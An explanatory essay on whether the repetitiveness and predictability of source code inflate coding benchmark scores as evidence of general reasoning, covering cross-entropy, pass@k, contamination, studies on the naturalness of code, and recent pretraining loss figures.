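# Does the predictability of source code inflate coding benchmarks as evidence of general reasoning?

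## What the question means and how coding tests work

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. This text can include source code, the instructions that programmers write for computers. AI developers measure their models partly with coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Many people take a high score as a sign that a model reasons well in general, not just about code.

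Scores on the older benchmarks are close to the maximum. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the leading models score at least 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real bugs from open-source projects, the top score reached 95.0% in June 2026. Scores are lower on some other tests. The same review gives a score of around 60% for BigCodeBench, whose problems require many different software libraries. *BenchEvolver* (2026) presents a set made mostly of harder versions of competition problems, on which eight strong models scored between 27.5% and 62.6%.

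Source code is also unusually repetitive text. Programmers reuse the same loops, library calls and variable names far more than prose writers reuse sentences. A system trained to predict text could therefore pass many programming tests by continuing patterns that appeared thousands of times in its training data. The question is how much of a high score comes from this and how much is evidence of reasoning.

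### How a language model predicts code

Before a model can process a program, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives each a number (Wong, Hang and colleagues' 2023 review, *Natural Language Generation and Understanding of Big Code for AI-Assisted Programming*). The Python line `for i in range(n):` might become eight tokens: `for`, `i`, `in`, `range`, `(`, `n`, `)` and `:`. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The simplest such predictor, an n-gram model, uses only the previous n−1 tokens and counts what followed them in existing text, while modern models use far more context.

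The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a near-certainty has almost none. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over a text of N tokens:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | context)

Suppose a model gives `for` a probability of 1/8, `i` 1/2, `range` 1/2 and `n` 1/8, and is practically sure of the other four tokens. The surprisals are 3, 1, 1 and 3 bits, plus roughly nothing for the rest. That makes 8 bits over 8 tokens, so H is 1 bit per token. Six of the eight bits fall on `for` and `n`, where the programmer decides to write a loop and how long to run it. The brackets and the colon cost nothing because Python's grammar demands them. A low average can thus sit alongside a few choices that are hard to predict. The figure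 also depends on the model as much as on the text, since a better predictor finds the same program less surprising. (Some papers call cross-entropy log-perplexity or pretraining loss and use natural logarithms, which makes the numbers about 30% smaller.)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, adjusts the model's parameters to minimize cross-entropy on an enormous body of text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Codex on 100 billion tokens from public Python files. Cross-entropy on code outside the training set fell smoothly as they made the model larger. They also found that answers that were more predictable to the model were more often correct. A variant of Codex solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one answer each, and 44.5% when it wrote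 100 answers per problem and the researchers kept the one with the highest average log-probability.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, changes the training target. The model writes complete answers, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Programs suit this well because a computer can run them against tests, which provides what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and much of the field call a verifiable reward. The reward depends on whether the program passes the tests, not on whether it resembles code on the internet, so "only predicts likely code" is an incomplete description of a current model. Pretraining still matters a great deal because it determines which answers the model tries, and rewarding success teaches the model little if no attempt succeeds.

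Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to the abilities a model gains in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems of two to ten operations. Within that range, reinforcement learning made an existing ability more reliable: a single attempt was more likely to succeed, but the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts did not rise. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, reinforcement learning raised that share as well, provided the problems used in reinforcement learning were of the same difficulty.

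Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a starker case from programming in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming notation for puzzles based on an old browser game. On one family of these puzzles, a model with four billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model produced none. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, and switched to the all-or-nothing reward once the model had made some progress. The model barely improved for about 450 further training steps, then its success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family. The model had no existing code in that notation to copy, so this is decent evidence that training can teach a model a procedure it could not previously carry out. However, the result covers only one narrow family of puzzles, and the model had hundreds of practice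 problems from that family.

A model's coding score can also rise substantially without extra exposure to code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained another four-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on competition maths problems, and its HumanEval score rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on ordinary chat requests instead, with a second model grading the replies, raised the score to 82.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, based on an analysis of errors in maths answers. The training may instead have taught the model to make proper use of coding ability it already had, and the nearly equal gain from chat requests fits that explanation at least as well.

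### How a coding test produces a score

HumanEval has 164 problems, each giving the name and inputs of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the body, and a computer runs the result against tests the model has not seen, 7.7 per problem on average. The answer counts only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues used tests rather than comparing the answer with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. Benchmarks of this kind give no credit for resembling familiar code, so predictability can raise a score only by helping the model write programs that work.

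The problems in this small set vary a lot in difficulty. Codex's chance of passing was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied the training data, already held solutions to many published exercises, but they did not claim that each one was a new kind of problem.

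The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. To estimate it, researchers generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n; they then average over the problems. With four answers of which one is right, pass@1 is 1/4. Three of the six possible pairs include the right answer, so pass@2 is 1/2. For Codex, pass@1 was 28.8% and the share of problems solved within 100 answers was 70.2%, which means that a working program was often somewhere in the model's range without being the one it was likeliest to write. Passing is also weaker than being correct, since a wrong program can slip through a handful of tests. HumanEval+, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it, adds roughly 764 tests per problem to catch such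 cases.

In HumanEval, the model submits one answer without being able to test it. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to open and edit files, run programs and read error messages before submitting. A poor first guess matters less in these benchmarks because the agent can find its mistakes and fix them. The score therefore measures the model and its tools together.

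### From a pass rate to reasoning

The argument from a coding score to general reasoning has three steps:

1. The model passed the tests.
2. Therefore it worked out the solutions.
3. Therefore it reasons well in general.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and personality tests. They call it a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. It breaks the inference from a score into stages, each with its own conditions. If one stage fails, the conclusion may fail even though the others hold.

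Predictability could give a model a couple of ways to pass a coding test without working out the answer. First, the model may have already seen the answer. Researchers call it contamination when the benchmark's problems or solutions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. Contamination violates the most basic condition on Freiesleben and Zezulka's list, that the test data be independent of the model, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do even on new problems of the same sort.

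A problem may also be new but typical. For example, summing the odd numbers in even positions requires checking whether each number is odd and whether its position is even. Both checks are common in Python, and the only real decision is to combine them. The test data can be completely independent of the model, and the score may predict very well how the model will do on similar exercises, but it doesn't establish how the model would do where no close precedent exists. Programming tasks lie on a scale from pattern completion to novel problem solving. Pattern completion means producing a solution by continuing or lightly adapting code that is common in the training data. Novel problem solving means producing a correct solution whose decisive steps cannot be taken from similar examples. Most programming, by people or machines, falls between the two.

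A pass rate leaves out most of the evidence about where a given solution falls. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges compared full records of how different models had solved problems that all of them got right. Estimates based on those comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of estimates based on scores alone. In coding, hiding the models' written reasoning from the judges more than tripled the error.

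Even if a model does work out its solutions, the skill might be specific to code, which has exact rules, a vast supply of examples and instant feedback. Legal disputes and medical diagnoses offer less of each. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, inferring general reasoning from coding performance would require evidence that the performance holds up on other kinds of problem, and a theory of what the underlying ability is and how it relates to other abilities. They doubt that anyone yet has such a theory for language models.

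If a step in the argument fails, its conclusion may still be true. A model may reason very well and also have memorised the test, in which case its score is poor evidence of its reasoning.

### What "inflated" has to mean

Testing whether predictability inflates coding scores requires a measurable definition of inflation. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) defines it narrowly as the difference, in percentage points, between a model's score on a public benchmark and its score on a matching set of questions that the model cannot have seen. The paper reports gaps of up to 16 points among twenty models on a test of common misconceptions. This definition concerns exposure to one particular test, but it can be extended to other kinds of familiarity, such as familiarity with well-known problem types, telling variable names, popular libraries or the programming language itself.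 A kind of familiarity inflates a coding score to the extent that the score falls when that familiarity is removed and difficulty stays the same. If the score does not fall, that familiarity did not inflate it, however predictable the code is.

The condition that "difficulty stays the same" is awkward because a benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) expresses the score as a weighted average, S = ∫ s(z) dν(z), where s(z) is the model's success rate on problems of difficulty z and ν describes how the benchmark's problems are spread over the range of difficulty. A model that solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones scores 80% on a test with four easy problems for every hard one, but 70% on a test with three easy problems for every two hard ones. This ten-point drop comes from the change in the mix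 of problems, not from familiarity.

The most careful attempt to keep the mix constant comes from school mathematics. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems to mirror a popular public set called GSM8k, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, and two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. Even so, the researchers describe the match as approximate. Some models' accuracy dropped by as much as 8% on the new problems, while that of the leading models of the day barely dropped. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do the arithmetic even though its public score was inflated.

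Coding researchers would struggle to repeat the check with older models. For HumanEval, the natural candidates are models that predate its release in 2021, but Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved none of its problems and GPT-J solved 11.4%. Models that fail nearly every problem can't be used to show that two sets of problems are equally hard. An easier approach is to compare problems published before and after a model's training data ends, but the later problems may differ in other ways. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points to datasets split by date in which a classifier can tell old items from new by topic and style, without using the language model. The only exact method on Braun's list is to divide a pool of problems at random before training and include one half in the training data, which requires control of the training.

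Even with better matching, familiarity would still be part of what makes a problem easy, for people as well as models. If an exercise is rewritten in a language with strange rules, the underlying algorithm stays the same, but an expert human would slow down too. Some of any fall in a model's score therefore reflects the extra work of applying those rules. Item response theory, the standard statistical technique, is of limited help. It estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of models together, from the record of which models solved which problems, so it rates a hard problem as easy if every model has memorised it. Human solve rates on both versions are a better measure of difficulty, where available.

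Near-perfect scores create the opposite risk, that a real dependence on familiarity goes unnoticed. If the exercises are far too easy for a model, it may also pass the unfamiliar versions, even though it relied on familiarity for the originals and would need it for harder ones.

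## How predictable source code is

Researchers measured how repetitive code is well before large language models existed. Most used n-gram models, which predict much less accurately than current systems but are easier to interpret.

### Java compared with English

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) compared ten open-source Java projects, about 15 million tokens, with 3.8 million tokens of English from two standard collections of prose. They deleted the comments from the code and split the rest into tokens. For each project, they trained an n-gram model on 90% of the lines and measured its cross-entropy on the other 10%, then averaged over ten such splits. They did the same for the English. They also used smoothing, a standard correction that reserves a little probability for unseen sequences, because a raw n-gram model gives any sequence absent from its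 training data a probability of zero, which makes the surprisal infinite.

English had a cross-entropy of about 10 bits per token without any context and just under 8 with longer contexts. Java's cross-entropy fell much further, levelling off once the model used sequences of three or four tokens, and ended below 2 bits for some projects. An average of 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to choosing among four.

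Hindle and colleagues worried that this gap might merely reflect Java's simpler grammar. If so, they reasoned, a model trained on one Java project should predict the other nine about as well as it predicts its own. But every project was easier to predict from its own code, so some of the regularity is specific to individual projects, which have their own names and habits. Rahman (2018) objects in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, a master's thesis, that all ten projects share Java's grammar, which makes code easier to predict both within and across projects. The test therefore shows that grammar doesn't explain the whole gap between Java and English, but it can't show how much grammar does explain.

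### How long a fragment must be before it is unique

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) estimated how much of a program could be written solely by copying and pasting fragments of existing code. They examined about 6,000 projects in C, C++ and Java, 420 million lines in total, and extracted every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens from each project. They counted a token as redundant if at least one run containing it also appeared in another project.

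They ran the test twice, first on the exact text and then after replacing names consistently, so that `path[i]` and `word[k]` would match. They excluded import statements and matches between duplicate files, which a later section covers. The table gives the median share of redundant tokens for Java and C++, generally the most and least repetitive of the three languages. The line counts assume about seven tokens per line.

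| Length of fragment | Java, exact | Java, names replaced | C++, exact | C++, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (1 line) | 69.5% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 tokens (3 lines) | 9.6% | 72.2% | 3.2% | 48.1% |
| 35 tokens (5 lines) | 3.9% | 23.0% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 77 tokens (11 lines) | 1.8% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 120 tokens (17 lines) | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Almost every line of code, taken alone, has a match somewhere, at least in structure. The exact text of a three-line fragment is usually new, but in Java 72% of such fragments match other code in structure, and 88% do if one token may also differ. By about eleven lines nearly everything is unique, and Gabel and Su think that many of the remaining matches are deliberate copies. A function of that length is therefore usually new as a whole, even though almost every line in it has a structural match elsewhere.

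These percentages would probably be higher today because training corpora are larger. Gabel and Su's corpus held about 3 billion tokens, while Codex alone trained on 100 billion. The increase might be modest, though. When Gabel and Su repeated the measurement for one game with larger and larger samples of their corpus, the share of redundant tokens rose quickly at first but was levelling off before they had used half of it. Redundant code can also still be hard to write, since the programmer with the broken keyboard has to find the right fragments among hundreds of millions of lines and put them in the right order.

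### One line, token by token

The brackets and the colon in the earlier `for` loop were practically certain, but not every symbol is. Take a Java program that handles bank withdrawals and must check that the account holds enough money:

`if (balance >= amount) {`

The probabilities below are invented, but they are of a plausible size for a model that has read the preceding lines.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | What settles it |
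|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 1/8 | 3 bits | The programmer decides to test something |
| `(` | almost 1 | about 0 | Grammar requires it after `if` |
| `balance` | 1/16 | 4 bits | The programmer decides what to test |
| `>=` | 1/4 | 2 bits | The programmer decides how to compare |
| `amount` | 1/4 | 2 bits | The programmer decides what to compare it with |
| `)` | 1/2 | 1 bit | The programmer decides to end the condition |
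| `{` | almost 1 | about 0 | Convention; grammar allows leaving it out before a single statement |

The line has 12 bits of surprisal over seven tokens, or 1.7 bits per token. The opening bracket is the only token that Java's syntax fully determines. The brace is nearly certain because most programmers write it, even where Java doesn't require it. The condition could have continued with `+ fee`, so the closing bracket carries a little surprisal.

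Researchers who want to separate content from grammar usually delete the syntax tokens, meaning brackets, semicolons, keywords and operators. Here that would leave `balance` and `amount`. If their probabilities stayed the same, average surprisal would rise 75%, to 3 bits per token, even though the program was the same. But the deleted tokens carried half of the total surprisal. One of them, `>=`, determines whether customers can withdraw their full balance. Most syntax tokens are easy to predict, but some are real choices, and deleting all syntax tokens removes those choices too.

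### Code without its syntax tokens

In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) made this deletion in 134 projects across seven programming languages, with about 23 to 26 million tokens per language. The detailed figures come from Rahman's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study. Syntax tokens made up between 41% of the code (in Ruby) and 61% (in C#). In Java they made up 59%, and brackets, semicolons and other separators alone made up 44%.

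Deleting the syntax tokens raised the cross-entropy of a three-token model by 90% in Java and 82% in Python. In Scala it rose by only 13%, although 54% of Scala's tokens were syntax, so the effect depends on more than the number of such tokens. English books needed 2.7 times as many bits per token as Java before the deletion, but only 1.4 times as many after it. Rahman also compared Java with English from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For sequences of two or more tokens, that English needed 10 to 20% more bits than Java without its syntax tokens. The published paper concludes that code is still more predictable than English, but only slightly.

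Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) reached a rather different result in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*. They compared five programming languages with general English, using similar amounts of text for each. They deleted operators, punctuation and most keywords from the code, which left names, types and literal values such as numbers. They also deleted punctuation and 196 common words, such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, from the English. With a three-token model, the gap between Java and English was about 3.0 bits before the deletions and 5.5 bits after them. With an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a running memory of earlier text, the gap widened from 4.3 to 6.6 bits.

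Both studies found that code becomes harder to predict without its syntax tokens, and their results for English differ. Rahman reports deleting common words from the English too, but the ratios imply that the English figure barely changed. Java's figure rose by a factor of 1.9, which is enough by itself to lower the ratio from 2.7 to 1.4. Casalnuovo and colleagues removed the easy words from English at the same step as the brackets from code, and the remaining English words became harder to predict by an even larger amount than the remaining code.

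The comparison also depends on the choice of statistic. If deleting the easy tokens raised English from 8 bits to 13 and code from 3 bits to 7, the gap would grow from 5 bits to 6, but the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.9. Researchers could therefore use the same data to report that code had become relatively more predictable, based on the gap, or relatively less predictable, based on the ratio. Casalnuovo and colleagues also compared medians, which give little weight to the occasional very surprising token, such as a newly invented name, whereas Rahman's averages count it in full.

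A smaller difference is that Rahman reduced the words in the Stack Overflow text to their stems, so that "opened" and "opening" became the same token. This makes English look more predictable, and Rahman did not do the same to the Java names. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues attributed conflicting findings, apparently those of Rahman's group, to a different way of removing the syntax markers.

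The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the remaining difference but disagree about its size. Syntax accounts for a large part of the very low cross-entropy of ordinary code, and the remaining names and calls are still easier to predict than the content words of general English. I would not put a single number on the remaining difference, which ranges from "slight" to several bits depending on which English text is compared and which statistic is used.

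Haskell, a language known for very compact programs, also shows why deleting syntax can mislead. As complete text, it was the least predictable of the five programming languages that Casalnuovo and colleagues studied. Once syntax was deleted, the LSTM predicted Haskell's remaining words much more easily than Java's. The team infers that much of the information in Haskell code is in its syntax, which a count of names alone would miss.

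### Grammar and writers' habits

Even without its brackets, a program still reflects its grammar, which limits where each name can go. Casalnuovo and colleagues therefore also used parse trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of a sentence or program fit together. For English, they used trees that linguists had corrected by hand. They wrote each tree out as a sequence, gave the model the grammatical labels, and measured surprisal only on the words or code tokens. Because the labels already give the model the structure, it gains little from one language having a stricter structure than the other.

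With the larger of the two LSTMs, the gap between Java and English shrank from 3.4 bits to about 0.9. The model predicted 23% of the Java tokens, mostly brackets and dots, with complete certainty, compared with about 5% of the English tokens. This suggests that structure accounts for most, but not all, of the gap.

However, in both code and English, a parse tree reveals some of the writer's decisions as well as the rules of grammar. In the withdrawal example, it would show that the programmer had chosen to write an `if` statement and to put a comparison in it. The 2.5 bits that disappeared therefore don't measure grammar alone. The comparison is also uneven because each English tree covers a sentence while each Java tree covers a whole file.

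Comparing different kinds of English separates grammar from habit more cleanly, because they all follow much the same grammar. Casalnuovo and colleagues studied essays by learners of English, United States federal law, NASA directives and cooking recipes, with science fiction and Shakespeare as non-technical comparisons. The table gives the approximate median differences under an LSTM. The baseline for general English is the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of many kinds of writing.

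| Text | Bits below general English | Bits above Java |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Science fiction novels | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| NASA directives | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Learners' essays on 20 questions | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Learners' essays on about 1,000 topics | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Federal law | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Recipes | 5.1 | 1.1 |

Federal law is within about 1 bit of Java in predictability, while Shakespeare is more than 4 bits away. Grammar can't explain that gap, so style and subject matter can shift predictability by several bits. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that writers, including programmers, fall back on familiar phrases when a text is hard to write or when a misreading would have serious consequences. They regard these results as consistent with the theory rather than as proof of it.

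I find the evidence for effort weaker than the evidence for habit in general. Recipes are the most predictable of these texts, but they are not the most difficult to write. A simpler explanation may be that they cover a narrow subject with a small vocabulary. Learners may repeat themselves because they know fewer words, not because they prefer familiar ones. The two literary collections partly control for narrowness, since one has a single author and the other a single genre, but a genre of novels is still much broader than recipes.

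A later experiment by Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues tests habit more directly by keeping the meaning fixed. A programmer can increase a counter by writing `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i`. Java treats the two as equivalent, but most programmers would strongly prefer the first. The researchers trained models on Java and Python projects, then rewrote expressions in unseen code without changing what they computed. In Java they also swapped variable names and added or removed optional brackets. The models generally gave the rewritten code a lower probability than the original. In a separate experiment, people also tended to prefer the versions the models rated more probable. Grammar and the task cannot explain this preference, because both versions are grammatical and do the same job.

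Some of code's predictability also comes from repetition within a file, because programmers invent a name and then use it repeatedly over the next few lines. Casalnuovo and colleagues gave a three-token model a cache, or additional memory, of sequences from the latest 5,000 tokens. This lowered the surprisal of Java by about 1.2 bits but had no effect on general English. It also lowered the surprisal of federal law, which defines terms and then repeats them. On coding benchmarks, this predictability is separate from the kind that comes from having seen the solution before. A model can reuse the names in a problem it has just read even if it wasn't trained on that problem or anything like it.

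### Function calls and larger patterns

Much of modern programming consists of calling functions that somebody else has written. A bank's program opens a file in much the same way as a hospital's. To measure how predictable this use of libraries is, Rahman deleted everything from the Java corpus except names from Java's standard library, including those of its functions and classes. Java without syntax tokens needed about 30% more bits than these sequences of names, and English books needed 50 to 90% more. Complete Java code, including brackets, was still more predictable than the library names alone.

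It makes sense that library names are easier to predict than other names, since thousands of projects use `String` while few define a class called `BankAccount`. Some of code's predictability therefore comes from many projects using the same libraries, and a model could lose that benefit when a task uses an unfamiliar one.

Calls to a project's own functions are harder to predict. In *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion*, Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues (2020) reduced each piece of Java code to the sequence of functions it called, and trained on more than 14,000 projects. In the projects they held out, 24% of the functions in Amazon's toolkit for its cloud services were new, compared with 1% of those in a library for using Twitter. A plain n-gram model ranked the functions that a programmer could legally call at a given point no better than an ordinary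 programming tool did. Their own model, which compared the surrounding calls with similar sequences from other projects, placed the right function among its first ten suggestions up to 85% of the time.

N-gram models may miss such patterns because the important parts are often far apart. Rahman gives the example of a loop that reads both halves of each pair in a table. In four pieces of code that do this, the pattern spans 30 to 38 tokens, with different names and other operations in between. The four have little text in common, but they all contain the same pattern in a graph that records only the calls, the loop and how data passes between them.

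In the Java corpus, the most common fifth of four-part graphs accounted for 72% of all occurrences, compared with 51% for the most common fifth of four-token sequences. The patterns had to include part of the standard library, so these shares don't describe all code. Still, they suggest that a search for matching text underestimates how much of a program follows a familiar plan. A solution can solve a standard problem in the standard way without sharing a long run of tokens with any training example.

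### A measure that ranks code above English

One study appears to contradict all of this. Febres, Jaffé and Gershenson (2013), in *Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages*, compared 49 programs with 156 English and 158 Spanish texts and reported higher entropy for code. Their measure uses only the frequency of each word:

h = −Σ (f/L) log_D (f/L)

Here L is the length of the text in words, D is the number of different words, f is how often a given word occurs, and the sum runs over all the different words. The measure ignores word order, so it doesn't reflect the fact that an opening bracket always follows `if`. Because the base of the logarithm is D, the result always lies between 0 and 1. It describes how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, not how many bits each word needs. A program that used four words equally often would score 1, although each word would need only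 2 bits.

Programs use far fewer different words than prose. The curves that Febres and colleagues fitted to their data predict about 1,800 different words in a 10,000-word English text and about 620 in a program of the same length. They also predict lower entropy for the program, at 0.78 of the maximum for its vocabulary against 0.83 for the English. That is equivalent to 7.2 bits per word for the program and 9.0 for the English.

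Code scores higher only when both texts have the same D/L, the ratio of distinct words to total words. At a ratio of 0.2, for example, the program scores 0.86 and the English 0.84, but this compares a program of about 500 words with an English text of about 7,300. Febres and colleagues say their result holds for texts of similar length, but their curves do not support this. Their ranking results from the scale and from matching texts by D/L, and it gives no reason to doubt that code is easier to predict in context.

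### Predictable text and difficult decisions

Every cross-entropy figure in these studies was measured on finished code written by human programmers. When the model predicts the seventh token of a line, the first six are the programmer's. On a benchmark, the model has to continue from its own earlier output, and if it started with the wrong approach ten lines ago, predicting the rest of that approach perfectly won't make the solution correct.

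Small amounts of uncertainty also add up. The withdrawal check averaged only 1.7 bits per token, but it totaled 12 bits, so a model sampling tokens from its probabilities would write that exact line about once in 4,000 attempts. For a function of 100 tokens at 2 bits each, the chance of reproducing the exact text is 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The chance of solving the problem can be much higher, since a huge number of other programs may do the same job. The task description also narrows the options. If it says the program must refuse withdrawals larger than the balance, the check becomes far more predictable than it was from the preceding code alone.

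The surprisal of a token also doesn't measure how hard it was to choose correctly. Some of the 4 bits for `balance` may reflect doubt about the name, but `funds` would have worked just as well. Now suppose the model gave `>` a probability of 1/2 and `>=` only 1/4. The more predictable line would then be wrong, because it would stop customers from emptying their accounts. Both versions are common in ordinary Java. To choose between them, the programmer has to work out what should happen when the two amounts are equal.

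## What predicting code well says about a model

A model that correctly predicted `>=` rather than `>` in the withdrawal check would need some understanding of what should happen when the two amounts are equal. This suggests an objection to the idea that predictability inflates coding scores. If predicting the next token sometimes requires working out what a program does, then skill at predicting unseen code is itself a sign of intelligence.

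Take this line from a file of tests:

`assert median([7, 1, 4, 9, 2]) == 4`

A model could predict most of this test from the many test files in its training data. But that data probably doesn't contain this exact list beside its median, so the model has to find the middle value to give the final number, `4`, a high probability. Real code has many places like this, such as a return statement whose variable depends on the previous thirty lines.

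Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a strong version of this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He calls progress on this process the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki also proposes that AI companies use the resulting measure to agree on limits to development.

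### Prediction as compression

Pachocki describes the predictor as a compressor, and the two are equivalent. Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to shrink a file. It uses roughly as many bits for each token as the token's surprisal, so a model with lower cross-entropy on a text produces a smaller file. Anyone with the same model can recompute the same probabilities and recover the text exactly. The withdrawal check has 24 characters, which normally take up 192 bits. Its surprisal was 12 bits, so arithmetic coding could store it in about 12, provided the recipient already had the preceding lines.

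Researchers have long suspected a close connection between compression and intelligence, and some have equated the two. Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on public language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They found that a model's average benchmark score rose nearly linearly with how well it compressed text.

That result can't settle this question, because the study used benchmark scores, including coding scores, to measure intelligence. If familiar patterns inflate coding scores, a model that knows more of those patterns will both compress code better and score higher, so compression and scores will still have a linear relationship.

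Loss is nevertheless useful for forecasting benchmark scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a loss specific to each task as an intermediate step in predicting the scores of two larger models. The error was below 2 points on four tests of knowledge and common sense, and averaged 4 points over all the tasks. But predicting one kind of text well doesn't necessarily mean predicting another well, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures prediction separately on 546 kinds of English and code.

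### The entropy of code and the cross-entropy of a model

"Code is easy to predict" is a claim about code, while "this model predicts code well" is a claim about a model. Let P stand for the true probabilities with which programmers write each token in a given context, and Q for the model's probabilities. Then

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P, Q) is the model's expected cross-entropy. H(P) is the entropy of the code, the average surprisal of an ideal predictor that knew P. D(P‖Q) is the extra surprisal from the model's errors, and it is never negative.

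Suppose that at some point in a program, programmers write `<` half the time, and `<=` and `>` a quarter of the time each. The best possible predictor averages 1.5 bits here in the long run. A model that gives each symbol a probability of one third averages 1.58 bits, so its inaccurate probabilities add 0.08 bits.

The n-gram figures in the previous section were cross-entropies, so they give only a rough upper bound on the entropy of code. A simple n-gram model has a low cross-entropy on Java largely because Java is repetitive. But when two models are tested on the same text, the entropy H(P) is the same for both, so any difference between their cross-entropies comes from the models. A falling loss on a fixed body of code is therefore evidence that models are getting better at predicting that code.

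### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. The losses were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of training. The news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the first three figures in the table below. The third is for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

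*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token. On that reading, dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, so 0.99 is about 1.43 bits. The last column gives the probability that would produce the same loss if the model assigned it to every correct token.

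| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. If both models split the text into the same tokens, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes an average 100-token passage e¹⁵, or about three million, times more probable under the newer model. The bits in this table can't be compared with the earlier figures for Java, because Hindle and colleagues counted each name as one token and deleted comments, while a modern tokenizer often splits a long name into several pieces.

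METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed how quickly the loss fell. Its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and roughly seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the change, compared with 0.07 in the three years before it.

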